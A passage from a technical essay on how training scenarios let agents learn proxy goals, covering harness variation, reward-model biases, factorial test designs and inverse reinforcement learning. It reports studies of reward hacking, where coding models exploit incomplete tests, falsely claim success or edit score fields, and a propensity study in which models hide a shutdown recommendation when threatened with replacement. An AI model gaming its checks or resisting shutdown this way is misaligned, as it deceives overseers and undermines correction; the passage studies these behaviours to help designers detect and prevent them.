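| 4 billion, PPO | 35.1 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 39.1 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30 billion, PPO | 36.3 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Without any of this training, the smaller model averaged 19.3 in the unseen combinations and the larger one 30.8. Sixteen of the 18 test combinations break the pattern linking system prompt, observation and context management, so the pattern did not prevent an overall gain. On one set of tasks, training in 18 harnesses lowered the larger model's score in the original harness by only 0.19 points.

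The researchers also trained models through OpenClaw, a complex outside harness, and tested them in Claude Code. With reinforcement learning, these models averaged 33.4 and 36.3, compared with 37.2 and 41.2 for models trained in the 18 harnesses. Fine-tuning on recorded OpenClaw runs gave averages of 35.1 and 38.1. When the researchers tested models in OpenClaw instead, training in the 18 harnesses raised the averages from 32.0 to 36.1 and from 36.7 to 41.2.

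Part of the gain over training on a single harness depends on which harness is used. With the smaller model and GRPO, training on the best of three other single harnesses gave a score of 36.1 in Claude Code, only 1.1 points below training on the 18 harnesses. In the unseen combinations, training on the 18 still scored 5.1 points higher than training on that harness.

Further experiments with the smaller model compared ways of choosing the training set. Each cell gives two scores, the first in unseen combinations and the second in Claude Code.

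| Training set | ClawGym-Bench | PinchBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 37.3 / 39.0 | 45.6 / 41.0 |
| Three harnesses, each version once | 48.8 / 43.8 | 49.0 / 48.8 |
| 18 random harnesses | 47.9 / 42.8 | 51.3 / 48.7 |
| 18 balanced harnesses | 52.8 / 45.4 | 56.2 / 51.5 |

The balanced set scored between 2.6 and 5.0 points higher than the random one. Three well-chosen harnesses did about as well as 18 random ones. But the comparison used a single random set, so some of the difference may be due to an unlucky draw.

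Training on all 243 combinations for the same number of steps also did worse than training on the 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations. With 16 tasks per step for 300 steps, each of the 243 came up only about 20 times, compared with about 267 times for each of the 18. Balance alone cannot explain this result, because the full set is perfectly balanced too. The way harnesses were assigned to tasks may have contributed, since a task's two harnesses differed in one component in the full set but in two components in the set of 18. Choosing the second harness at random instead of from the nearest ones lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.0 points, and using four harnesses per task was no better than using two.

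These experiments measure competence across harnesses and do not test which goal the agents learned. The harness changes, but the task and its reward stay the same, so an agent that had learned a shortcut the graders accept could show the same gains. On coding tasks, the method could help identify the learned goal if each of the 18 harnesses were used with both correct and wrong visible tests, making 36 combinations.

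### When training rewards the shortcut

In most recent experiments on shortcuts in language-model training, the model gets reward for taking the shortcut. These are cases of reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization, but they show why the hidden tests have to be correct.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete test program that accepted three exploits: returning an object that compares as equal to everything, ending the program early, and adding a file that changes how the tests run. By the end of training, the model passed 86% of the incomplete tests, but its pass rate on a complete set had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%. The model discovered the exploits by trial and error, even though the tests were hidden and it saw only the problem statement.

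Blocking some of the exploits shifted the cheating to those that remained. The researchers copied a partly trained model that already cheated about 40% of the time, and blocked two of the three exploits for each copy. After 60 more training steps, the copies were using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of their answers.

Rewarding another copy of the model with the complete tests reduced cheating from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. But when the incomplete tests were restored after 80 steps, cheating passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. So although a correct reward suppressed the shortcut, a later training stage with a faulty reward could quickly bring it back.

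IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study that Pin-Yu Chen's team presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The team trained language models by reinforcement learning in four small games:

- **Writing style.** Harmful and harmless requests came in different styles. The models learned to rely on style, and behaved safely in test-like situations but not in others.
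- **Self-grading.** The models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success regardless.
- **Summaries.** The reward measured how many phrases a summary shared with a reference text. The models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful.
- **Score field.** The models submitted code in a data file, and learned to change the score in that file instead of solving the task.

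IBM Research attributes the failures to flaws in the environment that can arise even when the reward function is correct. This fits the first game, where each kind of request came in its own style. A designer could separate the two by writing both kinds of request in every style. In the other three games, the reward itself favored false claims, shared phrases or an altered score, so the designer would have to correct it before varying the scenarios could help. IBM Research also reports that exploits carried over to new tasks, and that training one model on another's outputs could pass on the tendency to cheat, but it gives no figures for either effect.

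*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) separates the reward an agent sees from a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one text-based game, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini sometimes stepped on and off the same tile instead of going round the track. Because the prompts did not state the goal, the researchers also told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. This raised its hidden score from −9 to 22; a full set of laps earns the maximum of about 45. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward across several games, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened. The models settled on strategies that earned some reward before trying the safer ones.

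Models do not always learn a shortcut that the reward permits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize reward hacking from one coding problem to another. In supervised training, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

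### Reward models and matched pairs

Many tasks have no tests to check the answer. For these, developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model is itself a learner, and the pairs are its scenarios. If it learns to give higher scores to longer answers instead of better ones, any agent trained on those scores will be rewarded for the proxy.

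Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as possible proxies.

Suppose the better answer is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The rule "prefer the longer answer" is then right 80% of the time, and its correlation with quality is 0.6. Adding 600 pairs in which the better answer is shorter would reduce the correlation to zero. Large datasets may already contain such pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on 1,000 of them, taken from a collection of 140,000 human comparisons. In each, people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

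A matched pair isolates the proxy more precisely by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a wordier version of the correct one. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. All five reward models tested failed this check. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalized them. The developers had apparently overcorrected, much as an agent would learn to avoid green doors if the green door were usually wrong.

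Penalizing a single feature can also strengthen a different proxy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, because training changes the answers the model produces. They recommend training models on the corrected reward and measuring several features of the models' answers.

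Matched pairs can also be training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model to identify what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. For a second set of examples, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, since neither answered the question, though they still differed in length and style. The researchers did not need to list the misleading features. The method raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2%.

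If improved answers are usually longer, a reward model trained with the tied pairs could still learn to prefer the longer answer when that answer addresses the question and to score the two equally otherwise. This conditional rule would fit both kinds of artificial example. Excluding it requires pairs of relevant answers in which the better one is shorter.

### Features of a text that change together

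In a maze, a designer can move the cheese with one line of code and list everything else that changed. But rewriting a text to change one feature usually changes others, and the designer may not notice.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, using film reviews scored by a reward model. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to rewrite the reviews, changing only the first letter. The rewriter also fixed the typing errors. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be misread as the reward model penalizing reviews that begin with a vowel.

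To fix this, the researchers rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and they compare the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original.

| Version of the review | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

In the first two rows, the vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but the last two rows show no effect. Designers could build training pairs in the same way. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews.

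The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature under study. Typing errors fit this assumption well because the rewriter fixes them either way. Length may not fit, because the rewriter may add useful examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so the two sets of changes would not cancel.

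When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in simple comparisons of long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported preference for length may come from how it was measured. In the mathematics experiment by Fein and colleagues, the wordy answers were single rewrites of the concise ones, so the difference in scores may also partly reflect other changes the rewriter made.

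Even the settings of one factor can overlap. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tests which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows, using scenarios that language-model agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. One scenario offers a choice between the data formats JSON and YAML, but valid JSON is also valid YAML, so a JSON answer satisfies both instructions. The researchers therefore checked for JSON first. They also screened the scenarios for repeated wording, unbalanced option lengths and tasks that singled out one option.

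A factor can also combine several changes. In Bai and colleagues' tool interface, both alternative versions rename the tools and add dummy ones, so a designer who compares either one with the original cannot tell which change mattered. To separate the two changes, the designer would need one factor for the names and another for the dummy tools.

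## Testing which goal was learned and repairing the design

A designer cannot tell from training reward which of two aliased goals an agent has learned. After training, the designer can test the agent by freezing its weights, running it in scenarios where the goals require different actions, and recording what it does. Brown and Young ran tests of this kind with 276 pairs of objects.

### Reading the goal off the agent's choices

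Suppose a delivery agent has trained in the eight hand-built corridors, where D = AB and E = AC, and picks the correct door 95% of the time. It may be reading the address. It may instead be taking the green door by day and the other at night (B × D), or the nearer door on the ground floor and the farther one upstairs (C × E).

The designer tests each corridor first with the address on its original door and then with it on the other door, which makes 16 scenarios. The agent plays each scenario 25 times, with new wallpaper and other unlisted details every time. Without these changes, an agent that never acts at random would repeat itself, and the 400 episodes would provide only as much evidence as 16. The agent picks the correct door in 190 of the 200 episodes with the original address, but in only 60 of the 200 with the address moved.

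With a again standing for the agent's choice, the effect of any column X on it is

Σ(a × X) / n,

where n is the number of episodes. This is 1 if the agent always follows X, −1 if it always does the opposite, and 0 if X makes no difference on average. The agent followed the address in 250 episodes and not in 150, so the effect of A is (250 − 150)/400 = 0.25. B × D matches the address in the original corridors and is its opposite in the others, so the agent followed B × D in 190 + 140 = 330 episodes. That gives an effect of (330 − 70)/400 = 0.65.

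The error bars use Box and Hunter's formula for the variance of an effect, 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one response and n is the number of responses. They define an effect as the difference between the average responses at the two settings. The figure used here is half that difference, so its variance is σ²/n. A choice coded as ±1 has a variance of at most 1, so with n = 400 the standard error is at most 1/√400 = 0.05, and a 95% interval extends at most about 0.10 either way.

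| Column | Rule it represents | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Always go right | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| A | Go to the address | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| B | Take the green door | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| C | Take the nearer door | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| B × D, same as C × E | Day-and-night rule or floor rule | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

This agent mostly follows a conditional rule and is influenced somewhat by the address. If it had only lost its skill when the address moved, it would have chosen roughly at random in those cases, and A and B × D would have had equal effects. A designer who checked only the single factors would have seen a weak effect of the address and no sign of the conditional rule.

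Some rules produce effects in several columns. An agent that takes the green door by day and goes to the address at night has effects of 0.5 for A, B and B × D, and −0.5 for A × D. The 16 scenarios have 16 different columns, and with that many intervals, one may well exclude zero by chance. It is best to repeat the test before acting on an isolated small effect.

The test cannot separate the day-and-night rule from the floor rule, because the product BCDE is +1 in all 16 scenarios. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, a help page for experiment-planning software, advises reversing a single factor in such cases. Reversing B would produce the other 16 of the 32 possible scenarios, in which the two rules always disagree. But the repair described below excludes both rules, so the designer does not need to tell them apart and can save those scenarios for the final test.

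The error bars apply only to this one agent. Agents that differ only in their random seeds can learn different goals, so the designer should train several and calculate the effects for each before concluding that the generator is at fault.

### A factor test on 23 language models

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the same approach to language models. The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting it down. In each environment they varied 12 factors independently at random, with a few exceptions. Six were "strategic", such as whether the model was threatened with replacement or whether its goal conflicted with people's. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers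 collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

Because the behaviour was rare, they measured effects on its odds. If b is a baseline and cᵢ the contribution of factor i at its current setting, the probability of the behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)).

On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.2, although both are four percentage points.

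The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, but individual models varied a lot. The formula adds up each factor's separate contribution and has no terms for products of factors, so it could miss a conditional rule like the delivery agent's, which needs a B × D term.

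Järviniemi and colleagues argue that we learn more from how a behaviour changes than from how often it occurs. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps tell these explanations apart.

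That comparison is misleading if the researchers have already tuned the scenario to produce the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their environments because the first versions typically produced no bad behaviour. If they had tried many versions with a threat, kept the one that worked and only then removed the threat, the behaviour would probably have become rarer by regression to the mean, even if the threat had no effect. They therefore judged each adjustment on randomly chosen factor settings and models. A designer who looks for corridors where an agent fails should do the same, and then measure the effects in new episodes.

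### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Only a few simple rules could explain an agent's choice between two doors, but an agent in a maze could value any square to any degree. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer such values from behaviour, by assuming that the agent is maximizing some reward function and searching for one that explains its actions. In any single environment, many reward functions will fit the agent's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of this ambiguity.

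Representational unidentifiability means that the same incentives can be written as different reward functions. In Amin and Singh's setting, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to every state's reward changes no decision in any environment, so experiments cannot detect these differences and do not need to. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. They also exclude constant rewards, which make all behaviour equally good and so fit anything the agent does.

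Experimental unidentifiability means that the environments observed so far cannot separate rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Aliased goals are an example. If an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest route to square x, it may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it values y, and the distances give some idea of how much.

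Amin and Singh prove that a few environments can remove all of this second kind of ambiguity if the experimenter can connect states in any way. Their method has two stages.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Group the states into pairs. In each pair, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner, so the agent's choice reveals which state it prefers. A single environment can test every pair at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. About log₂ d environments are enough for d states, and the same procedure finds the worst state.
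2. **Measure the others against them.** In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it takes the gamble, raise α in the next environment. If it stays, lower α. Every state has its own α, so each new environment halves the uncertainty about all of them.

The number of environments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and ε = 0.01, it takes at most seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles, or 21 in total. The number is small partly because the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, so each environment gives up to 100 answers.

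Real generators are more limited. A maze builder can add walls but cannot make one step carry a mouse from one corner to the opposite one. Here, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method, in which the experimenter tracks all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far and next chooses the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of them. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume with n environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

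The experiments tested an approximate version in simulated 10 × 10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest mistake in any square's estimated value. With one maze, even the best combination of maze and analysis settings had an error above 5, so it could not reliably tell the main goal from the minor ones. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method reached about 0.97 after 16 mazes. It considered only ten random mazes per round, so even a crude search was worthwhile.

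### When two environments are enough

Two environments can be enough if the agent's choices are random in a known way. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) assume that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. How often it takes each action then shows which action is best and how much better one action is than another.

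With |S| states, observing such an agent in one environment leaves |S| unknowns, the long-run value of each state. Two environments leave 2|S| unknowns, but the same reward function must explain the behaviour in both, which gives a linear equation for every state and action. The experimenter can determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Like the earlier rank check on factor columns, this check needs only the environments, so a designer can run it before testing any agent. In a grid of 100 squares, two versions were enough even though they differed only in how often a move went in a random direction (40% or 20% of the time).

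But no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's goal if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. An agent might value sunshine, but its actions cannot reveal this if they don't affect the weather. Similarly, the delivery agent cannot influence the time of day. A hidden preference for daytime would do no harm in the corridor, but it could matter if someone later let the agent choose when to deliver.

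Designers often need only to predict what an agent will do in new environments, which is easier than finding its exact reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that all the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour give optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing the agent there would not rule any of them out. In a grid with wind from different directions, they met this condition after observing the agent under four wind patterns. The reward they inferred was wrong in places, but an agent trained on it still behaved optimally under a new wind pattern.

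### Choosing the next test

Expected information gain measures how useful a test is likely to be. It is the uncertainty about the agent's goal before the test minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose an agent is equally likely to follow the address or the day-and-night rule. Watching it in the original eight corridors provides 0 bits, because both rules choose the same door. If the address is on the door that the day-and-night rule doesn't choose, one episode provides 1 bit for an agent that never slips, or 0.53 bits for an agent that slips 10% of the time.

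Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose tests by regret instead. In each round, they sample reward functions that fit the behaviour observed so far. They then look for the environment where a policy based on the whole sample would fall furthest short of the best policy for each reward function, and ask an expert to demonstrate the task there. This avoids using demonstrations on differences that would never affect behaviour, or on impossible environments where every policy does equally badly.

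In a maze with three goal squares and some lava, this method located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Demonstrations in a single maze could reveal only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and some were impossible to solve.

The advantage over random choice was less clear in continuous control tasks. Each method in the table below learned a reward function from 50 demonstrations, and the researchers then trained new agents on that reward in unfamiliar environments. A score of 100 means expert performance and 0 means random behaviour.

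| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Half Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments generally helped. Choosing them by regret gave higher scores than choosing them at random in two tasks and lower scores in the other two, but all of these differences were smaller than two standard errors.

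The same idea can help establish the intended goal before training, when a designer has to ask people what they want. Suppose the designer shows someone two routes for a delivery robot and asks which is better. If the shorter route is also the only one that avoids grass, the answer will not show whether distance or grass mattered. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the environment and the two routes together. It samples several possible sets of preferences, plans the best route for each, and picks the pair of routes with the highest expected information gain. It also searches for the terrain that maximizes this gain.

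With simulated users, the correlation between true and inferred rewards reached 0.998 in a lunar landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in navigation. The method outperformed versions with random environments in all but one comparison, which was in navigation. In a study with 25 people, six questions per task gave median correlations of 0.97 on the tabletop and 0.78 in navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random routes in random environments. The researchers had told participants which preferences to express, so the study tested how well the method recovers a known goal but did not test vague or changeable wishes.

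Adaptive methods like these are most useful when each answer takes a person's time. A trained agent in a simulator can play thousands of episodes overnight, so a balanced or random test set is usually simpler. Searching for the best test makes more sense for a real robot, or when the generator has too many factors to cover.

### What these methods assume about the agent

All of these results depend on the agent or person acting nearly optimally. Amin and Singh assume perfect choices. Rolland and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Tung and colleagues allow random deviations from the best choice, provided that worse options are less likely to be chosen. Tung and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

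Trained agents make mistakes that do not fit these assumptions. If the upper floor is too dim for the delivery agent to read labels, it will appear to ignore addresses there. Brightening the floor would show whether poor visibility or the learned goal caused the errors.

Limited planning can also look like a different goal, because an agent that only looks one step ahead may take a small nearby reward even though nearness isn't part of its goal. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for environments that reveal how far ahead simulated agents plan and how much they remember. No single environment was best for every purpose, so a designer may need one test for planning ability and another for the goal.

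The factor effects in the corridor require weaker assumptions because they only describe what the agent chose. However, they give little help in predicting its behaviour in a differently shaped building, where an inferred reward function would be useful.

These theories also assume that the agent already has a fixed goal, which the environments only reveal, whereas training scenarios help to form the goal. So we can't infer how many scenarios an agent needs to learn all the rewards in a 100-state world from the fact that 21 environments could reveal them.

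### Reversing the signs

The right repair depends on why the agent learned the proxy. If the proxy and the goal always coincided in the training data, the generator needs to produce scenarios where they differ. If they differed in only a few scenarios, the designer should first raise the share of those scenarios. If such scenarios were already common, the proxy may be unusually salient, or training may have been too short.

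The delivery agent's problem is full aliasing, which statisticians often resolve with a foldover, a second set of runs in which they reverse the factor settings. Rocke's lecture slides, *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), give an example from a chemical plant where filtration took twice as long as in older plants. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs. The water supply, the temperature and the speed of adding caustic soda seemed to matter. But the column for each of these three factors was the product of the other two columns, so the results had four plausible explanations, each involving at least two of the factors.

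The engineers then ran eight more tests with every setting reversed. In the combined results, the coefficient for temperature shrank from −8.3 to −0.2, while the product of water supply and caustic soda had a coefficient of −8.1. Temperature had looked important only because its column matched that product in the earlier tests.

Reversing every sign changes the sign of any product with an odd number of letters, so in the eight corridors ABD and ACE change sign but BCDE does not. The combined set therefore has only I = BCDE, as with the movable address earlier. A is no longer aliased with BD or CE, and its only remaining alias is ABCDE. Box and Hunter state the general rule that repeating any fraction with all its signs reversed removes every alias between a single factor and a product of two.

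Reversing all five signs produces the same scenarios as moving the address. In the first corridor, for example, everything is on the left, and it is day on the ground floor. Reversing the signs puts everything on the right, at night on the upper floor, which is the seventh corridor with its address moved to the other door. Each of the other seven corridors also turns into a corridor with its address moved, so the reversed set is the same set the designer has already used to test the agent. Box and Hunter note that different ways of switching signs often lead to the same runs.

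Reversing all the factors again would achieve nothing, because BCDE has an even number of letters and its sign would stay the same. This is why Stat-Ease advises against reversing all factors in a resolution IV design. For designs with more factors, reversing only the goal's column gives the goal the most protection. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) shows that a foldover also provides an estimate of random error that does not depend on which effects the analyst includes, which is useful when each test is expensive, as with a real robot.

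### Retraining without creating a new alias

The new, reversed corridors should be mixed with the old ones in equal shares throughout training, so that the day-and-night rule and its opposite each earn only 0.5 on average. If the agent trained on the reversed corridors alone, the opposite rule would earn full reward. Training on the two sets one after the other could teach the agent to switch from one rule to its opposite.

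Any visible difference between the sets would create another alias. Box and Hunter warn that the average response may shift between two groups of runs, which they call a block effect. Suppose a graphics software update softens shadows, and only the second set uses it. The agent could then follow the day-and-night rule where shadows are sharp and its opposite where they are soft, and earn full reward in all 16 corridors. Rendering both sets again with the same software prevents this.

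Retraining from new random weights is safer than continuing to train the old agent, because Brown and Young's agents often kept preferences from an earlier stage. If starting again would cost too much, the designer can continue training but should check the effect of B × D as well as the reward.

The final test uses the 16 scenarios that the designer kept out of both training sets and the first test. In all of them BCDE is −1, so ABCDE is the opposite of A. An agent that learned the one remaining product rule would pick the wrong door every time. An agent that followed the day-and-night rule or the floor rule would be correct half the time.

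Suppose the retrained agent plays each of these scenarios 25 times and picks the correct door in 388 of 400 episodes. The effect of A is 0.94, but the designer should also check where the 12 mistakes occurred. If they are spread over all 16 scenarios, they are probably random errors. If all 12 come from one scenario, the agent fails there about half the time and may have learned an exception, so it needs more training on that combination.

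Once the designer uses these results to choose another repair, the 16 scenarios are no longer an independent test, and five factors leave no unused combinations to replace them. The next round can train on all 32 combinations, but its final test will need corridors that are new in some other way, such as a different building or different door labels. A generator with twenty factors has over a million combinations, so its designer can set aside a separate test set for every round before training begins.

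## Proxies nobody listed and proxies no environment can separate

Designers build test corridors from the same table of factors as the training corridors, so a proxy that depends on something outside the table can pass every test. Shah and colleagues collected several such cases from image classification. One skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. A pneumonia classifier seems to have relied on which hospital or X-ray machine the image came from. A designer listing factors for skin pictures would probably have thought of lighting and skin tone long before rulers.

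### What protects against an unlisted proxy

The protection depends on how the feature behind the proxy behaves in training.

| Proxy | Example in the corridor | What protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted rule that uses listed factors | The green door by day, the other door at night | A fraction of high enough strength |
| An unlisted feature that varies by chance | A scuff mark that happens to be on the right door | Randomization over many independent scenarios |
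| A feature that never varies in training | Carpet in every corridor | Nothing in the design |
| A feature that always follows from success | A chime after every correct delivery | Nothing, unless the designer can break the link |

Strength and randomization work even against proxies nobody has thought of, but they don't help with the carpet, which is in every training corridor. Carpet doesn't point to a door, but the agent could learn to read addresses where there is carpet and take the green door elsewhere. Constant features of the goal itself are just as risky. If every address label is white and nothing else in the corridor is, the agent may learn to look for a white rectangle and later deliver parcels to a door with a white takeaway menu stuck to it. An adversary that searches for high regret can't find these failures either, because the generator cannot produce bare floors or menus.

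An agent that wants to hear the chime behaves exactly like one that wants to deliver parcels. If someone later installs a button that plays the chime, the agent that wants the chime may press it instead of delivering parcels. The designer can separate the two goals by muting the chime after some correct deliveries and playing it after some wrong ones, while leaving the reward unchanged.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with the condition show a thin drain, which doctors insert to treat it. The classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, who are the people it is meant for. Training on X-rays of untreated patients would break the link between the drain and the condition. No scenario can separate the intended goal from reward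 itself in this way, because any scenario that rewards a delivery also rewards "do whatever brings reward".

### How many rules remain

High strength makes the wrong rules complicated, but there can still be many of them. The 16 corridors with E = ABCD leave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules that earn full reward. On average, these rules pick the right door in half of the 16 unseen corridors, and only 137 of them do so in at least 14.

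Training on all 32 combinations leaves only the intended goal, as long as nothing outside the table matters. If carpet matters too, there are 64 combinations, and training covers only the 32 with carpet. Then 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion, earn full reward. Some are very simple, such as "the address if there is carpet, otherwise the green door". The count doesn't measure how likely an agent is to learn any of these rules, which depends on the learner.

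### What a clean test shows

Suppose the designer tests a trained agent in n random corridors and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 corridors. The designer doesn't need a list of proxies for this calculation, and it holds however complicated the agent is.

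But the bound holds only if the corridors are independent draws from the distribution the agent will face in use. Suppose one test corridor in 1,000 has a fire door, and the agent fails in every corridor that has one. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, so it has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It would still fail every time in a building where every corridor has a fire door.

If no kind of scenario is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing, or about

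3w/n.

For the fire doors, w is 1,000, so the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. If a feature never occurs in testing, w is infinite, and no number of clean tests gives a bound.

### Screening hundreds of features

A designer can at least make the list of candidate proxies much longer. Engineers often have far more possible causes than they can test one by one, so they use screening experiments to find the few that matter. To screen a trained agent, the designer changes many features at once and records how often the agent still picks the right door.

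In a supersaturated design, there are fewer runs than factors. Woods and Lewis show one that fits ten factors into six runs. Every pair of its columns has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3, so any factor that matters makes all the others look slightly important too. Some overlap is unavoidable. For p factors in n runs, at least one pair must have a correlation of at least

√((p − n) / (n(p − 1)))

in size, or about 0.11 for 80 factors in 40 runs.

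The experimenter can remove factors in stages. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which five of 80 factors matter. The first 40 runs identified the two strongest factors and eliminated 64 others. Seven more runs identified another two and eliminated nine, and a final two runs identified the fifth and eliminated the remaining two. The total was 49 runs, although this was only one simulated example. On the same problem, a standard analysis of a single batch of data typically selects about 19 factors, most of them irrelevant.

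Group screening changes features in groups. It began with laboratories that pooled blood samples to find the few infected people cheaply. Woods and Lewis describe a version called sequential bifurcation, which compares a run with every feature at its low setting to one with every feature at its high setting. If the results differ, the experimenter splits the features into two groups and keeps splitting any group that makes a difference. Each split takes one more run. If one feature out of 1,024 matters, this takes 12 runs, and if five matter, it takes at most 44. If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, each run would need many episodes.

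A bundle can also contain features that nobody has named. A designer could replace all of the simulator's textures and, if the agent starts going to the wrong door, restore half of them at a time until they find the cause. This is one of the few ways to find a feature that never varied in training and that nobody thought to test. It works only if the new textures differ from the old ones in the feature the agent relies on.

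All these methods assume sparsity, meaning that only a few factors matter, and Woods and Lewis warn that a small experiment may miss important factors if many do. Most of the methods also assume that a factor involved in an important interaction has a large effect of its own. This assumption failed in some industrial experiments, and it fails for the day-and-night rule, where neither colour nor time of day has any effect when averaged over the other. In a simulation by Han and colleagues where interactions dominated the response, their default linear model failed, and the result depended on which measure of importance replaced it.

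Changes can also cancel out. Suppose an agent goes to the wrong door if only the carpet or only the lighting differs from training, but to the right door if both differ. Changing everything at once then has no effect, so sequential bifurcation stops after two runs without finding anything.

### Training models that disagree

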